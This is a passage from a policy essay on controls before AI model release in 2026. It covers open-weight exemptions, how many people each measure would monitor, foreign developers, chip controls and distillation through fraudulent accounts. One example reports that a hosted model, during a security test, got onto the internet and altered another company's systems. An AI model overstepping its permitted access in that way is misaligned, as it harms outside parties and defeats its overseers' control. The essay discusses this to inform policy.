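If the failure of recall were the main reason for control before release, the strictest rules would apply to models that nobody can recall. American policy in 2026 did nearly the opposite. The June order applied to hosted models. Ramkumar reported that the August framework covers only closed American models with leading hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight ones. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that exempt models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

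MacCarthy gives an example that is awkward for the exemption. During a security test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, officials would not ask to test version 1.2, even though Meta couldn't withdraw it once the weights were published.

Earlier measures don't fit the claim much better. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Congress never acted on Senator Hawley's bill, and the 2025 export rule exempted published weights. The European Union's AI Act is the best surviving example of control before release, though it doesn't require permission to publish. The November chip rule also applies before release, but it is meant to slow Chinese AI training.

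A simpler explanation is that governments control the companies and goods they can reach. Anthropic obeys a letter from the US Commerce Department, but Moonshot, a Chinese company, has no reason to. Officials can inspect a shipment of chips, but they have no similar way to inspect model weights shared by torrent. Companies that profit from open models have also campaigned against restrictions, and officials don't want American developers to fall behind Chinese ones. Failed recall seems to have changed what companies and legislators worry about before a release more than it has changed what officials can forbid.

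Some of the response comes from companies rather than governments. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a feature that Anthropic introduced in October to stop users editing their conversation history. The restriction makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning and train a competitor on it.

### Whom each measure would monitor

Controls before release differ greatly in how many people an authority has to watch. The table ranks them from fewest people to most, and the numbers are rough guesses.

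| Measure | Whom the authority monitors | Rough scale | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rules and tests for the largest models | Leading developers | Perhaps a dozen companies | The weights could do serious harm if they got out |
| Power to delay or forbid a release | The same developers | Perhaps a dozen companies | Tests find a catastrophic ability that no open model has |
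| Chip licences and location checks | Chip sellers and data centres | Thousands of businesses | Training a dangerous model takes many advanced chips |
| Identity and usage checks | Customers of hosted models | Millions of people | The checks apply only to dangerous abilities |
| Inspection of network traffic | Everyone with an internet connection | Billions of people | Hardly ever, since encryption and portable disks defeat it |
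| Approved programs only, on every chip | Everyone with a computer | Billions of people, all the time | A danger close to Bostrom's imaginary bomb |

Forbidding a release requires officials to watch only one company, but it also keeps the weights from everyone who would have used them honestly. The June order shows how much these users can lose even when a ban is easy to monitor.

The large step from businesses to their customers can also be hard to avoid. Stout argues that developers are well placed to stop competitors copying hosted models, because they can see payments, accounts and patterns of use. Anthropic found that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of

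16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

Many ordinary customers use a model that much. To find the fraudulent accounts, a company has to compare patterns across all its customers, including the honest ones.

The more severe the possible harm, the more likely and the better justified each further step becomes, but a step can become likely without being justified. Bostrom expects that after an easily made bomb had destroyed a few cities, people would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Frightened people might support the same policy after a much smaller attack. This is a reason to ask, before each step, for the kind of evidence that Kapoor and colleagues describe, and not just evidence that something bad has happened.

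*Lawful use* weighs against control before release. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that governments generally can't stop the spread of ordinary image generators, but that cracking down on versions tailored to make intimate images of people is feasible and warranted. Banning a general model, which has far more lawful users, would require much stronger evidence of danger.

*Foreign developers* make broader measures more likely but usually less effective. Suppose that five developers could each publish a certain dangerous model this year, with a 20% chance apiece. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is

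1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

A law that stops the three American developers from publishing lowers the chance that at least one developer publishes to 1 − 0.8^2 = 0.36. That is a large improvement, but if either foreign developer is certain to publish, the law won't prevent publication. It may also lead users to switch to foreign models. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and argues that restricting American releases would increase the world's reliance on them.

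Officials who can't stop a foreign developer may turn to importers, networks and users at home, who are easier to reach but didn't create the danger. An agreement between governments would be better. MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could cooperate on narrow risks such as biological weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that the United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction out of self-interest. None of this proves that China would agree to limit its open models, but a shared rule against releasing virologist-level weights seems much more achievable than a general ban.

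*Cheap hardware* has a similar effect. As long as a dangerous model needs thousands of advanced chips, officials can watch a limited number of data centres. Howard expected volunteers to train models together on gaming computers, in which case millions of homes would have the necessary hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that enforcement would then require "increasingly draconian measures". Chip controls are therefore most useful early on, though they can also spur the firms they target to innovate. In a study Stout cites, a 2007 US rule restricting exports to China reduced imports of the targeted goods at first, but the affected Chinese firms also spent more on research and filed more patents.

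Once a dangerous model runs on an ordinary laptop, a government would have to inspect people's computers or protect the likely targets directly. Screening DNA orders would intrude on far fewer people than inspecting computers.
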